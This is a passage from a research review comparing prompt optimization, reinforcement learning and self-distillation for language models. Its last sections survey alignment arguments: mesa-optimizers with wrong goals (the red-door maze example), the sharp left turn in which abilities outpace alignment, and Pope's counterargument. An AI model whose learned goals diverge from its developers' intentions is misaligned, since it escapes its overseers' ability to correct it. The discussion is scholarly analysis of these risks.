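GRPO raised the average score by only 3.7 points, which suggests a weak baseline. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They also accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update, which could mean that the weights changed only 25 times in the run. Low-rank adaptation is a less likely cause, since full fine-tuning on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap.

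Tiwari and colleagues, including Agrawal, later gave reinforcement learning far more attempts, using the same Qwen3-8B model and a newer algorithm that keeps GRPO's group advantages.

| Task | Before | GEPA alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Both, in alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output (CodeIO) | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 43.7% |
| Harder claims to check (HoVer-hard) | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 22.9% |

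Each training step used 256 rollouts. The CodeIO scores come from step 1,100, after about 280,000 rollouts, and 300 steps on HoVer-hard use about 77,000 rollouts. With that much experience, weight updates scored about 11 points higher than learning in text on CodeIO and nearly 10 points higher on HoVer-hard.

One experiment suggests that a larger budget would not have helped GEPA. The team gave GEPA a much larger budget on HoVer-hard, then started reinforcement learning with the resulting prompt. The final score was 18.5 percent, compared with 18.7 percent with the prompt from a normal run.

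Agents learn more from the first few thousand attempts through text updates than through weight updates, but weight updates can overtake text updates when attempts are plentiful, much as fine-tuning overtakes in-context learning when there are enough labelled examples. These tasks differ from the original six, so the results don't show how many rollouts GRPO would have needed to match GEPA on those six.

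### Against simple prompts

A method that improves on its starting point may still be no better than an ordinary prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested this on three open models of about 8 billion weights, using two baselines. One was an instruction to solve the problem step by step. The other was a prompt containing three of the model's own successful attempts, chosen at random.

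They compared these baselines with GEPA and two methods that collect advice in a list. In training-free GRPO, from *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), the model makes a group of attempts, as in ordinary GRPO, but a written comparison of the attempts replaces the numerical advantage, and its lessons are added to the context. The other method, ACE, stores short tips with a count of how often each has helped. The table shows how many points the best of the three methods scored above the better baseline. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

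| Task | Qwen3 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the name between two others in a list | −3.7 | +12.9* | +9.4* |
| Obeying exact rules for the output | +1.0 | +6.9* | +8.2* |
| Mathematics | −1.1 | −4.1 | +0.8 |
| HotpotQA | 0.0 | −0.1 | +4.2* |
| Operating apps | +0.6 | +2.4 | +2.2 |

Only 5 of the 15 differences are significant, even though choosing the best of three methods after seeing the results tends to inflate the differences. Some of the gains also have little to do with learning. On the output rules, GEPA's final prompt for Gemma 4 beat the step-by-step prompt by 6.9 points but scored 1.2 points lower than GEPA's starting prompt.

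Other gains came from learning the expected answer format. Ministral 3 often gave the right answer on HotpotQA but added too many words for the marking program to accept it, and Gemma 4 often forgot to mark its final answer in mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model pick out the answers instead, the gains shrank substantially. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found a similar effect with a DeepSeek model. GEPA raised the model's mathematics score from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, partly by telling it to give exact values instead of decimals. Learning the format is useful to someone who needs it, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

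The methods worked best when a model's failures resembled one another. Zhang and colleagues had a language model describe the cause of each failure, measured how varied the descriptions were, and found a correlation of −0.5 between variety and improvement. The name-finding questions all follow one template, so a single good rule can fix many failures. On more varied tasks, the collected lessons stayed about equally diverse from round to round, which suggests the models were storing separate tips without finding the principles behind them.

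Zhang and colleagues tried Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion weights and found that larger models didn't reliably do better, although they tested none of the leading closed models. They also didn't update any weights, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better on these tasks.

This result doesn't directly contradict GEPA's large gain on HotpotQA either. Agrawal and colleagues improved a system that searched in several stages and received feedback on missing documents, whereas here the model answered in a single response. Learning in text probably helps more when a system has many steps that can go wrong and the feedback shows which one did.

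### Whether the lessons carry over

Lessons about how an environment works can help with many tasks in it. In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a library of such lessons for GPT-4.1 mini. One lesson was that an object in a simulated household comes clean at the sink without anyone turning on the tap. With the library, the model's success rate on household tasks rose from 75.4 to 96.3 percent. The higher figure comes from the best of several rounds, chosen by its score on the evaluation tasks themselves, so it is somewhat optimistic.

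Lessons can also be too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimized a prompt for one set of command-line tasks and then for another. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set and 195 after the second, mostly with advice about individual tasks. The 103-line version hurt performance on new tasks. GEPA's standard instructions may encourage such specific advice, because they tell the model to record all the niche facts it can find about the task.

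IFBench also tests transfer, because its output rules differ from those in the training data. GEPA gained only 1.7 points on it with Qwen3-8B. A variant that merges parts of different prompts scored 28.2 percent, almost 9 points below the original prompt.

Text moves between models more easily than weight changes do. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B worked unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 62.0 percent. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the average to 65.2 percent. About half of the gain from the Qwen3-8B prompts came from HotpotQA, and the gain on LiveBench-Math was only 1.1 points.

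A search over prompts can also get stuck. Agrawal and colleagues found that always revising the current best prompt raised the average on four tasks by 6 points, while keeping a varied set of prompts raised it by 12. In a later ablation for *GEPA-Curator* (2026), however, the varied set made little difference. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA made Qwen3-8B better at tic-tac-toe but much more repetitive. In 200 games against a simple program, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6, and the model still played much worse than a basic one-step strategy.

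### Training a model to write better advice

GEPA relies on whatever ability a model already has to diagnose errors and rewrite prompts. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, trained that ability by reinforcement learning. Their model, with 4 billion weights, reads the current instructions and the results on a batch of problems, then writes new instructions. A second copy of the original model, which stays fixed, uses them to solve further problems. The advantage for the rewrite is

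$$A=\bar R(c_1)-\bar R(c_0)$$

where $\bar R(c_0)$ and $\bar R(c_1)$ are the average scores with the old and new instructions. Rewarding only the new score would favour a rewrite that lowers accuracy from 80 to 70 percent over one that raises it from 30 to 60. GRPO could correct for this by comparing several rewrites of the same instructions, but using the old score as the reference requires only one rewrite.

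The task was to turn questions into database queries. The team trained the model on one collection of databases and tested it on five others. The same 4-billion-parameter model wrote the queries in every case.

| What wrote the instructions | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting prompt) | 57.2% |
| The 4-billion-weight model, untrained | 62.2% |
| GEPA | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5% |
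| GPT-5 | 65.2% |
| The 4-billion-weight model, trained | 67.3% |

Training doubled the improvement over the starting prompt, from 5 points to 10, and put a small model slightly ahead of two much larger ones from 2025. The trained model could also write useful instructions for other models without further training.

This is meta-learning of the kind described earlier. Slow weight updates on many databases produced a model that learns a new database faster through text. A program still selects which version of the instructions to revise next, so the weights contain only part of the learning procedure. The scores also don't account for the resources used in the outer training.

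### Learning in text and weights together

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) introduces E-SPL, which runs several prompts in parallel and uses the same rollouts both to update the weights and to revise the prompts.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *COEVO*, argue that a high reward is a poor guide to revising a prompt during training, because it can favour a strategy that works now and stop the model from exploring others. Every five training steps, their program measures how varied the model's output is and how much the model attends to each part of the prompt. If the output has become too uniform and the model attends little to the advice, the program adds an alternative strategy. If the model attends closely to the advice, the program softens the wording. In one run, "must invoke" a tool became "consider invoking". The program keeps a revision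 only if it has the intended effect without hurting performance too much.

On AIME 2025, a model with 4 billion weights trained this way got 44.3 percent of its attempts right, compared with 41.6 percent for a version modelled on E-SPL. It solved 73.3 percent of the problems at least once in 12 attempts, compared with 66.7 percent for the other version. The test has only 30 problems, so the second gap amounts to two problems, and training used a single random seed. The results are encouraging but don't establish that COEVO's way of choosing revisions is better.

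The evidence from Tiwari and colleagues is stronger because it covers more tasks and more ways of combining the methods. They ran GEPA again after every six steps of reinforcement learning. The combination matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 70 percent as many on mathematics. Rollouts fell by less than steps did, because GEPA's rollouts made up about 42 percent of the total at this setting. Cutting steps by a factor of three therefore cuts rollouts by a factor of only about 1.75, unless the program reuses some of GEPA's rollouts for training.

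Alternating also left the model better able to learn new tasks. In a run that switched from checking claims to predicting program output, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone improved from 18.5 to at most 21.1 percent on the second task in 200 steps, while the one trained with the combined method reached 39.8 percent. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to smaller weight changes, since the prompt could hold much of what was specific to each task.

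To find out where the learning had gone, they tested weights and prompts in different combinations on HoVer-hard.

| Weights | Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Evolved during joint training | 10.6% |
| Jointly trained | Original | 11.6% |
| Jointly trained | Evolved for the original weights | 17.9% |
| Jointly trained | Evolved during joint training | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Original | 16.4% |
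| Reinforcement learning alone | Evolved afterwards | 19.3% |

The jointly trained weights and prompts worked best together. With the original prompt, the jointly trained model did worse than the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Much of what it had learned about the task was therefore in the learned prompt rather than its weights.

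## Moving what was learned in context into the weights

Tiwari and colleagues' model loses what it learned from its prompt whenever the prompt is missing, so someone has to supply the text again each time. Self-distillation, also called context distillation, can make the text's effect permanent. The same model serves as teacher, with the text in its context, and as student, without it. Training changes the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.

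### The loss

Let $c$ be the material, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use the loss

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The KL term is zero when the two agree exactly. Gradient steps change only the student.

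Suppose the material is "B's mother is A" and the question is "Who is A's son?" The teacher has the sentence in its context, so it gives B a high probability. The student doesn't, so it gives B almost none, and the gradient step makes B more likely after that question. Fine-tuning on the sentence alone never requires this prediction, but training on the teacher's predictions still needs someone to supply the question.

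*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning is a special case of the same loss, with the KL term reversed. The target then gives a probability of 1 to each token of a fixed reference text. If the text says "Myanmar", fine-tuning pushes the probability of that word towards 1 and the probability of "Burma" towards 0. A teacher that has read the text might give them 0.7 and 0.3, and the student's loss is then lowest when it matches those probabilities.

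The teacher's predictions can therefore stay closer to the original model's than a fine-tuned model's do. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, using a task that requires choosing the right call to a software tool. With a worked answer in context, the model solved every example, compared with 42 percent without one. Its predictions then differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats (a unit like bits, but based on natural logarithms), while a fine-tuned model's differed by 1.26.

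### Whether the student or the teacher writes the answers

The loss compares the teacher's and student's predictions on a set of answers. Researchers call the training on-policy if the student writes those answers and off-policy if the teacher does. On-policy training corrects the student in situations it will face later, including those that follow its own mistakes. In off-policy training, the student practises continuing good answers that it might never have started itself.

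When the student writes the answers, its first few words can leave the teacher little to correct. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a company memo. Asked about the marketing team, the teacher would describe its leadership, as the memo does, but the student writes a generic description. After a few generic words, the teacher also predicts generic words. On chemistry questions, the divergence between teacher and student was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of a student-written answer as in the last quarter. On questions about Wikipedia articles on natural disasters, training on teacher-written answers reached 78 percent accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens as training on student-written answers, but student-written answers gave a better final score.

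In Talaei and colleagues' method, the student writes until its prediction and the teacher's differ by more than a set threshold, and then the teacher writes the next token. The loss still covers every token. On three tasks, the method used 38 to 69 percent fewer training tokens than training on student-written answers and came within 1.4 points of the same accuracy. In one experiment, the teacher's share of the tokens fell from as much as 43 percent early in training to between 1 and 5 percent at the end.

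The best choice also depends on the task. Zuin and colleagues compared teacher-written and student-written answers on ordinary tasks and on tasks that contradict what the model knows, such as arithmetic in base nine, where 7 + 5 is written 13. Teacher-written answers added a median of 8 points on the contradictory tasks and little on the others. A student that still calculates in base ten rarely writes the working it needs to learn from.

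For agents, having the student write its own attempts also requires an environment that responds to each action. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) defines the loss over whole attempts. The environment responds to a given action the same way for teacher and student, so only their choices of action contribute to the divergence. Estimating that loss directly would still require new attempts, so the paper uses one-step branches that need no further interaction. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) cuts off recorded interactions just before each of the model's responses and has the student write only that response.

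### How much of the gain survives

To test the learning of new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which happened after Qwen2.5-7B's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about each article. The strict score requires every detail of an answer to be right. Indirect questions, such as "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?", don't mention the event.

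| Method | Strict score | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Original model with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation, teacher has article and answer | 89% | 98% |
| Self-distillation, teacher has article only | 75% | – |

The share of the in-context gain that survives is

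$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{original score}}{\text{score in context}-\text{original score}}$$

It is 98 percent when the teacher has both article and answer, and 82 percent when it has only the article.

The version with answers uses the same facts as the articles, but it isn't the same data because GPT-5 had already found the relevant passages and combined the details. The model that read the article in context got no such help. The article-only version is a fairer comparison, although its training still used GPT-5's questions, which indicate what is worth remembering. The 9 percent from next-token training may also understate what fine-tuning can do, since the model saw each article in only one wording.

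The 9-point lead over fine-tuning on questions and answers isn't a comparison on the same data either, because the fine-tuned model never got the articles. In a further test, the teacher had only the answer, so self-distillation used exactly the same data as fine-tuning. It did worse than the article-only version, which puts it below 75 percent, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues distilled lessons instead of facts. A model attempted 30 problems and wrote general advice based on its attempts, without seeing the right answers. The team produced 300 sets of advice this way, picked the one that helped most on separate problems, and trained the student model for 50 steps to work without it.

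| Task | Original model | Advice in context | After self-distillation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 79.0% | 80.9% | 148% |
| Crossing a grid with hidden rules (Frozen Lake) | 6.3% | 31.4% | 38.3% | 127% |
| Pushing a box to a target (Sokoban) | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% | 114% |

A perfect copy of the teacher would score 100 percent, so copying alone doesn't explain the excess. Ye and colleagues suggest that the student got an additional learning signal from practising on problems the original model didn't have. They also chose the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the student's scores. The difference on Sokoban is only 7 of 128 games. Most or all of the benefit probably survived, but these results don't establish that distillation reliably improves on the context.

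The student can also copy habits that make sense only with the context. Shenfeld and colleagues' model sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

### Training on documents without any questions

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) introduces DiSC, a method that trains on only the documents themselves, so no model has to write questions or answers. DiSC picks several sentences from a document. The teacher predicts each sentence from all the text before it, and the student predicts the same sentence without that text.

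Four models were trained on 5,000 invented news passages that changed known facts, then tested on 500 multiple-choice questions. The table compares the best settings among those that lowered the model's scores in following instructions, mathematics and coding by no more than about 5 points each.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5% | 36.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1% | 33.9% | 44.9% |
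| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 32.6% | 37.4% |

Even without that limit on forgetting, fine-tuning beat these DiSC scores only on Qwen2.5-3B, where it scored 44.6 percent. Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't test the models with the passages in context, so it is unknown how much of the in-context gain carried over into the weights. They also trained every model for only one epoch, which may have been too little for fine-tuning.

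This comparison matches the data well, but it changes two things at once. DiSC replaces the usual target with the teacher's probabilities and hides the earlier sentences from the student. Hiding them could matter by itself, since Park and colleagues' models learned almost nothing from answers they could already predict from earlier text in the same training example. Ordinary fine-tuning on single sentences would separate the two effects, but Padmanabhan and colleagues' comparisons don't include it.

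### What the model forgets

Updating a model's weights for a new task can damage its older skills, which doesn't happen when the material is only in the context. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models with fine-tuning and with self-distillation on the same worked answers for three tasks, then measured the average change on six general tests.

| New task | Original score | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Change in older skills, fine-tuning | Change in older skills, self-distillation |
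|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | −12.1 | −1.0 |
| Tool calls | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | −9.5 | −0.1 |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | −5.3 | −0.1 |

Fine-tuning does the most harm to skills that developers add after pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues found the largest losses in mathematics, coding and following instructions, the skills that had improved most between the pretrained model and its finished version. In three of the four models, the correlation between a skill's earlier improvement and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news passages cut Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 49.9 to 24.5 percent, while the DiSC setting in the table above cut it to 44.3 percent.

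Zuin and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 1,200 self-distillation runs across five tasks and two models. They also fine-tuned on the same reference answers, with a wider choice of learning rates. Each cell below shows the gain on the new task and then the average change on five general tests, in percentage points. The self-distillation results are for the settings with the largest gains on the new task.

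| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B, self-distillation | Ministral-3-3B, fine-tuning | Ministral-3-3B, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | +25, −3.4 | +28, −2.3 | +62, −6.0 | +45, −0.6 |
| Chemistry | +36, −5.7 | +36, −0.1 | +34, −5.0 | +32, −3.9 |
| Positions on a grid | +72, −7.7 | +61, −1.6 | +79, −20.6 | +56, −9.2 |
| The same with the compass rotated | +97, −13.1 | +88, −1.8 | +95, −13.5 | +76, −2.8 |
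| Base-nine arithmetic | +59, −7.9 | +51, −2.8 | +58, −5.5 | +40, −4.5 |

Models learned more with fine-tuning in eight of the ten cases, but they forgot less with self-distillation in all ten. This corrects the impression from the earlier study that self-distillation is better on both counts. Someone who needs one narrow skill may reasonably choose fine-tuning, but forgetting matters more for a general assistant because it has more skills to lose.

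It is less clear why self-distillation causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, attribute this to using answers written by the student, but in Zuin and colleagues' runs, whether the student wrote the answers changed forgetting by a median of less than one point. Another possible explanation is that self-distillation keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that larger shifts in predictions were associated with more forgetting for the news passages but mostly with less for biomedical documents, though they compared only six training methods in each case.

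On the chemistry task, Talaei and colleagues report the least forgetting with their mixed method, a loss of 1.4 points on general tests, compared with 4.5 for student-written answers and 6.6 for teacher-written ones. But Shenfeld and colleagues report a loss of only 1.0 point with student-written answers on the same model and task, although their general tests differed slightly. The advantage of mixing may therefore depend on how well each team tuned its training.

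### Weight updates or the training target

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from trial and error. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, attempted each training problem 20 times. The context usually held the previous answer, the verdict on it and any other feedback. The team then trained each model, without this memory in its context, to match the predictions it made when given a memory that had led to a correct answer.

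| Training | Qwen3-8B, new problems | Olmo-3-7B, new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers from the same attempts | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| GRPO | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| Self-distillation | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Fine-tuning and self-distillation drew on the same attempts, so the difference of 4.8 to 6.5 points comes from how each method used them. Answer length probably explains part of it. Self-distillation made the models' answers 1.6 times as long, while fine-tuning made them slightly shorter. Shenfeld and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a reasoning model on medical answers without the reasoning. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent, and self-distillation raised it to 43.7 percent.

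The share of the in-context gain that survived the move into the weights can't be calculated here. The models solved 86 and 78 percent of the training problems when given a successful memory, but each memory was specific to one problem and would not help with a new one.

These results support the narrow conclusion that weight updates can store new facts in a form that a model can use to answer indirect questions. The failure of next-token training on the disaster articles therefore isn't inherent to weight updates, and much of it comes from what the model was trained to predict. The results of augmenting the training data with inferences made in context also support this conclusion.

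When the data are already worked answers to the kind of question in the test, ordinary fine-tuning often teaches more than self-distillation does, and fine-tuning's main weakness is forgetting. Self-distillation also needs a model that learns well in context, because the teacher has to draw the conclusions first. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, but self-distillation led by 4 points at 7 billion weights and by 7 points at 14 billion. It also took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning. None of these experiments separately tests strict reversals of isolated facts, where ordinary fine-tuning fails most clearly.

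### Repeated cycles

A model could in principle repeat the cycle of learning in context, moving the gain into its weights, and using the improved weights to learn more. With fixed material and a fixed teacher, the loss reaches zero once all the student's predictions match the teacher's. Another cycle can then help only if the updated model makes better use of the same material or collects new material.

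Gains on separate tasks can accumulate. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on their three skills in turn, and it kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next. But the model learned each skill from outside demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that learning one skill makes it better at learning another.

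Chen and colleagues came closer to a repeated cycle by updating the weights after every one, two or five attempts while the model was still exploring. The scores are the percentage of problems solved within 24 attempts.

| Weight updates during exploration | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 84.5% |
| After every attempt, every 2 or every 5 | 80.5–80.8% | 84.1–85.2% |

The updates made exploration take 1.5 to 3.8 times as long and brought no consistent gain. The experiment ran each setting once and measured success on the problems the model was working on, so a longer series of new problems might give a different result.

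Another kind of feedback loop arises when the teacher's weights follow the student's during training. After each step, the new teacher is a mixture of the old teacher and the updated student:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T+\alpha\,\theta$$

With $\alpha=0$ the teacher never changes, and with $\alpha=1$ it has the same weights as the student and differs only in its context. Zuin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with $\alpha$ up to a point that depended on the task and the model, then fell. In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B at $\alpha=0.25$, accuracy on every task was no higher than before training. Ye and colleagues got 53.9 percent on Sokoban with a fixed teacher and 18.8 percent with one that had the same weights as the student. Updating the teacher to follow the student gives it what the student has learned, but also the student's errors, which further training then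 reinforces.

These results don't show whether gains accumulate steadily over many full cycles or plateau. Ye and colleagues improved their advice over 30 problems but moved it into the weights only once. To find out, researchers would need to run many rounds in which each updated model gathers new experience and they distil it into the weights. After every round, they would need to measure what the model can do and how quickly it learns the next task.

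## The claim that an inner learner could outpace the training that made it

Some alignment researchers expect a learner inside a trained network to outpace the training that made it, perhaps suddenly. They reached this view before most experiments on in-context learning, by reasoning about what training rewards and by comparing training to evolution. Nobody has yet run a long series of cycles in which a model learns in context, moves the gain into its weights and then learns better than before.

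### Optimizers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

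A system can do something well without being a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Likewise, a transformer that fits the examples in its context by ridge regression learns from them without necessarily comparing plans or pursuing an objective. Learning quickly doesn't require a goal, so an inner learner could outpace outer training without being a mesa-optimizer. Fast in-context learning is therefore only weak evidence for mesa-optimizers.

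A toy model in the paper shows why training might favour a network that searches. Suppose there are $N$ situations and each needs a completely different strategy. Outer training can supply $P$ bits of optimization in total, where one bit cuts the remaining options in half. It spends $f(x)$ bits on building a network that can do $x$ bits of optimization by itself, and divides the rest among the situations:

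$$\text{optimization per situation}=\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

With made-up values of $P=10{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$, the best choices are:

| Situations | Best $x$ | Bits from outer training | Total bits per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With two situations, the best use of outer training is to work out nearly everything in advance. With 200, it is best to devote all of it to the inner search, because preparing each situation directly would supply only 50 bits. This agrees with the experiments in which transformers learned new tasks from context only after training on enough different ones. But the model describes what outer training builds, not how quickly the result improves afterwards.

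The paper's argument about speed is narrower. Outer training can correct a network only after it has acted, while an inner search can adapt to a new situation immediately. If the network also has a memory that lasts between episodes, it could build on its earlier thinking faster than weight updates align its goals with what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues considered such networks completely hypothetical in 2019. Language-model agents that write advice for their later attempts now have a simple version of this memory, although human-written code often selects what to keep.

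A capable inner optimizer could have the wrong goal. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to head for red things instead of doors. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Human evolution is the best-known example of an outer process producing an inner learner with different goals. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, and it produced brains that learn during a lifetime. People used those brains to invent computers and contraception. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen, but they warn that the analogy won't survive close scrutiny.

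Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rely on the comparison more heavily. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some AI will begin to work well far outside its training environments and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and Soares expects the AI to need no specific training for its most impressive feats either. Soares also predicts that the AI's alignment will not keep up with this leap in ability, and calls the event a sharp left turn. Self-improvement could cause such a turn, but Soares doesn't think it is necessary, because humans overtook other animals without it.

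In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky adds an argument about timing. Yudkowsky estimates that humans took up farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Most advanced technology, including contraception, came even later and developed very quickly compared with natural selection. Many of the conditions that had kept human behaviour in line with spreading genes therefore broke down at about the same time, too quickly for natural selection to compensate.

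Both give similar explanations for why abilities would generalize further than goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions in any field, so many kinds of training push a network towards the same sound ways of reasoning. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards those its developers intended. A network can do well on every training example and still have goals that differ from the intended ones in other situations.

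Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Training on varied tasks produces a network that learns or plans for itself.
2. This inner learner gains abilities much faster than outer training can add or correct them.
3. Its abilities extend far beyond the training tasks, because good reasoning works in every field.
4. Its goals match the developers' intentions only in situations like those in training.
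5. A sudden gain in ability therefore leaves its alignment behind.

Soares's version of the claim depends more on how broadly the abilities apply than on how fast they grow, while Yudkowsky's depends on both. Experiments on in-context learning can test the claims about speed and breadth, but they don't measure goals.

Yudkowsky expects critics to say that gradient descent differs from evolution, and replies that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence. But a single case is weak evidence about a different process unless the same mechanism operates in both.

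### Pope's arithmetic

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training lacks the mechanism. In most species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and natural selection changes them slowly. Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned, so learning, which had always been fast, began to accumulate across generations.

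Pope estimates the size of this effect by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2\times60\times60\times24\times365\times20\approx1.26\times10^9$$

That is roughly 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches the next generation, that is still about 120,000 updates' worth, and culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

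The calculation compares numbers of steps, so it assumes that one brain update adds as much useful information as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks a brain update probably adds more. Even if it added a thousand times less, culture would still be about 100 times as fast as natural selection, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

In this account, brains improved gradually, and human progress sped up because people stopped losing nearly everything they had learned. An AI developer could reproduce the effect only by giving an inner learner billions of times more optimization than the outer process and then, before each outer step, deleting what the inner learner had learned. Pope considers this absurdly wasteful and notes that developers put most of their computing power into training one large model. Reusing all the computation behind earlier models wouldn't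 cause a comparable jump either, because each leading model uses several times more computation than the last.

Figures for language models support this. By the rule of thumb used earlier, reading a token takes about a third of the computation that training on it does, so the inner learner doesn't use billions of times more computation than the training that made it. GPT-3's inner learner could take at most 2,048 steps, one per token, before its context was full. A context of a million tokens allows a million steps, which is still less than a thousandth of the number Pope gives for a human generation.

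Pope also cites MAML, whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer loop, and the later finding that removing almost all the inner updates hardly reduced accuracy. This evidence supports the argument less well because the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, and because MAML's inner loop updates weights instead of reading a context.

None of this rules out a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in what AI can do. Pope describes two ways it could happen. AI systems could contribute more to AI research than humans do, or they could seek out new training data that give them useful abilities. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance. Gathering data seems riskier to Pope because training data affect a model's values more than its architecture does.

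Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working as abilities improve. As evidence, Pope lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and foresees no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. Pope recommends testing this prediction. The advances are ordinary improvements, such as better training settings and more efficient arithmetic, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a sudden jump in abilities.

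### What deployed models lose

Pope's argument that AI has no backlog of discarded learning fits training better than use after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and then deploying it. A deployed model loses whatever it learns during a conversation unless someone saves it as text.

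*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares models' failure to retain what they learn in context to a form of amnesia, and argues that a way to store this learning in the weights may be closer than most people think. Continual learning means learning from new experience over a long period without losing old skills, and an overhang is unused potential that a single advance could release. If there is such an overhang, deployed models resemble humans before culture, and a method for keeping the useful part of millions of conversations could cause a jump in their abilities.

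One reason to expect a smaller jump than humans made is that pretraining already gives a model a large share of what human culture has written down, which people before culture didn't have. Another is that self-distillation can move lessons from the context into the weights, although updating the weights during exploration brought no consistent gain in the one small experiment that tried it. Pope's arithmetic is a good reason not to treat evolution as evidence for a jump in AI, but it doesn't rule one out.

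### Selecting and accumulating ideas

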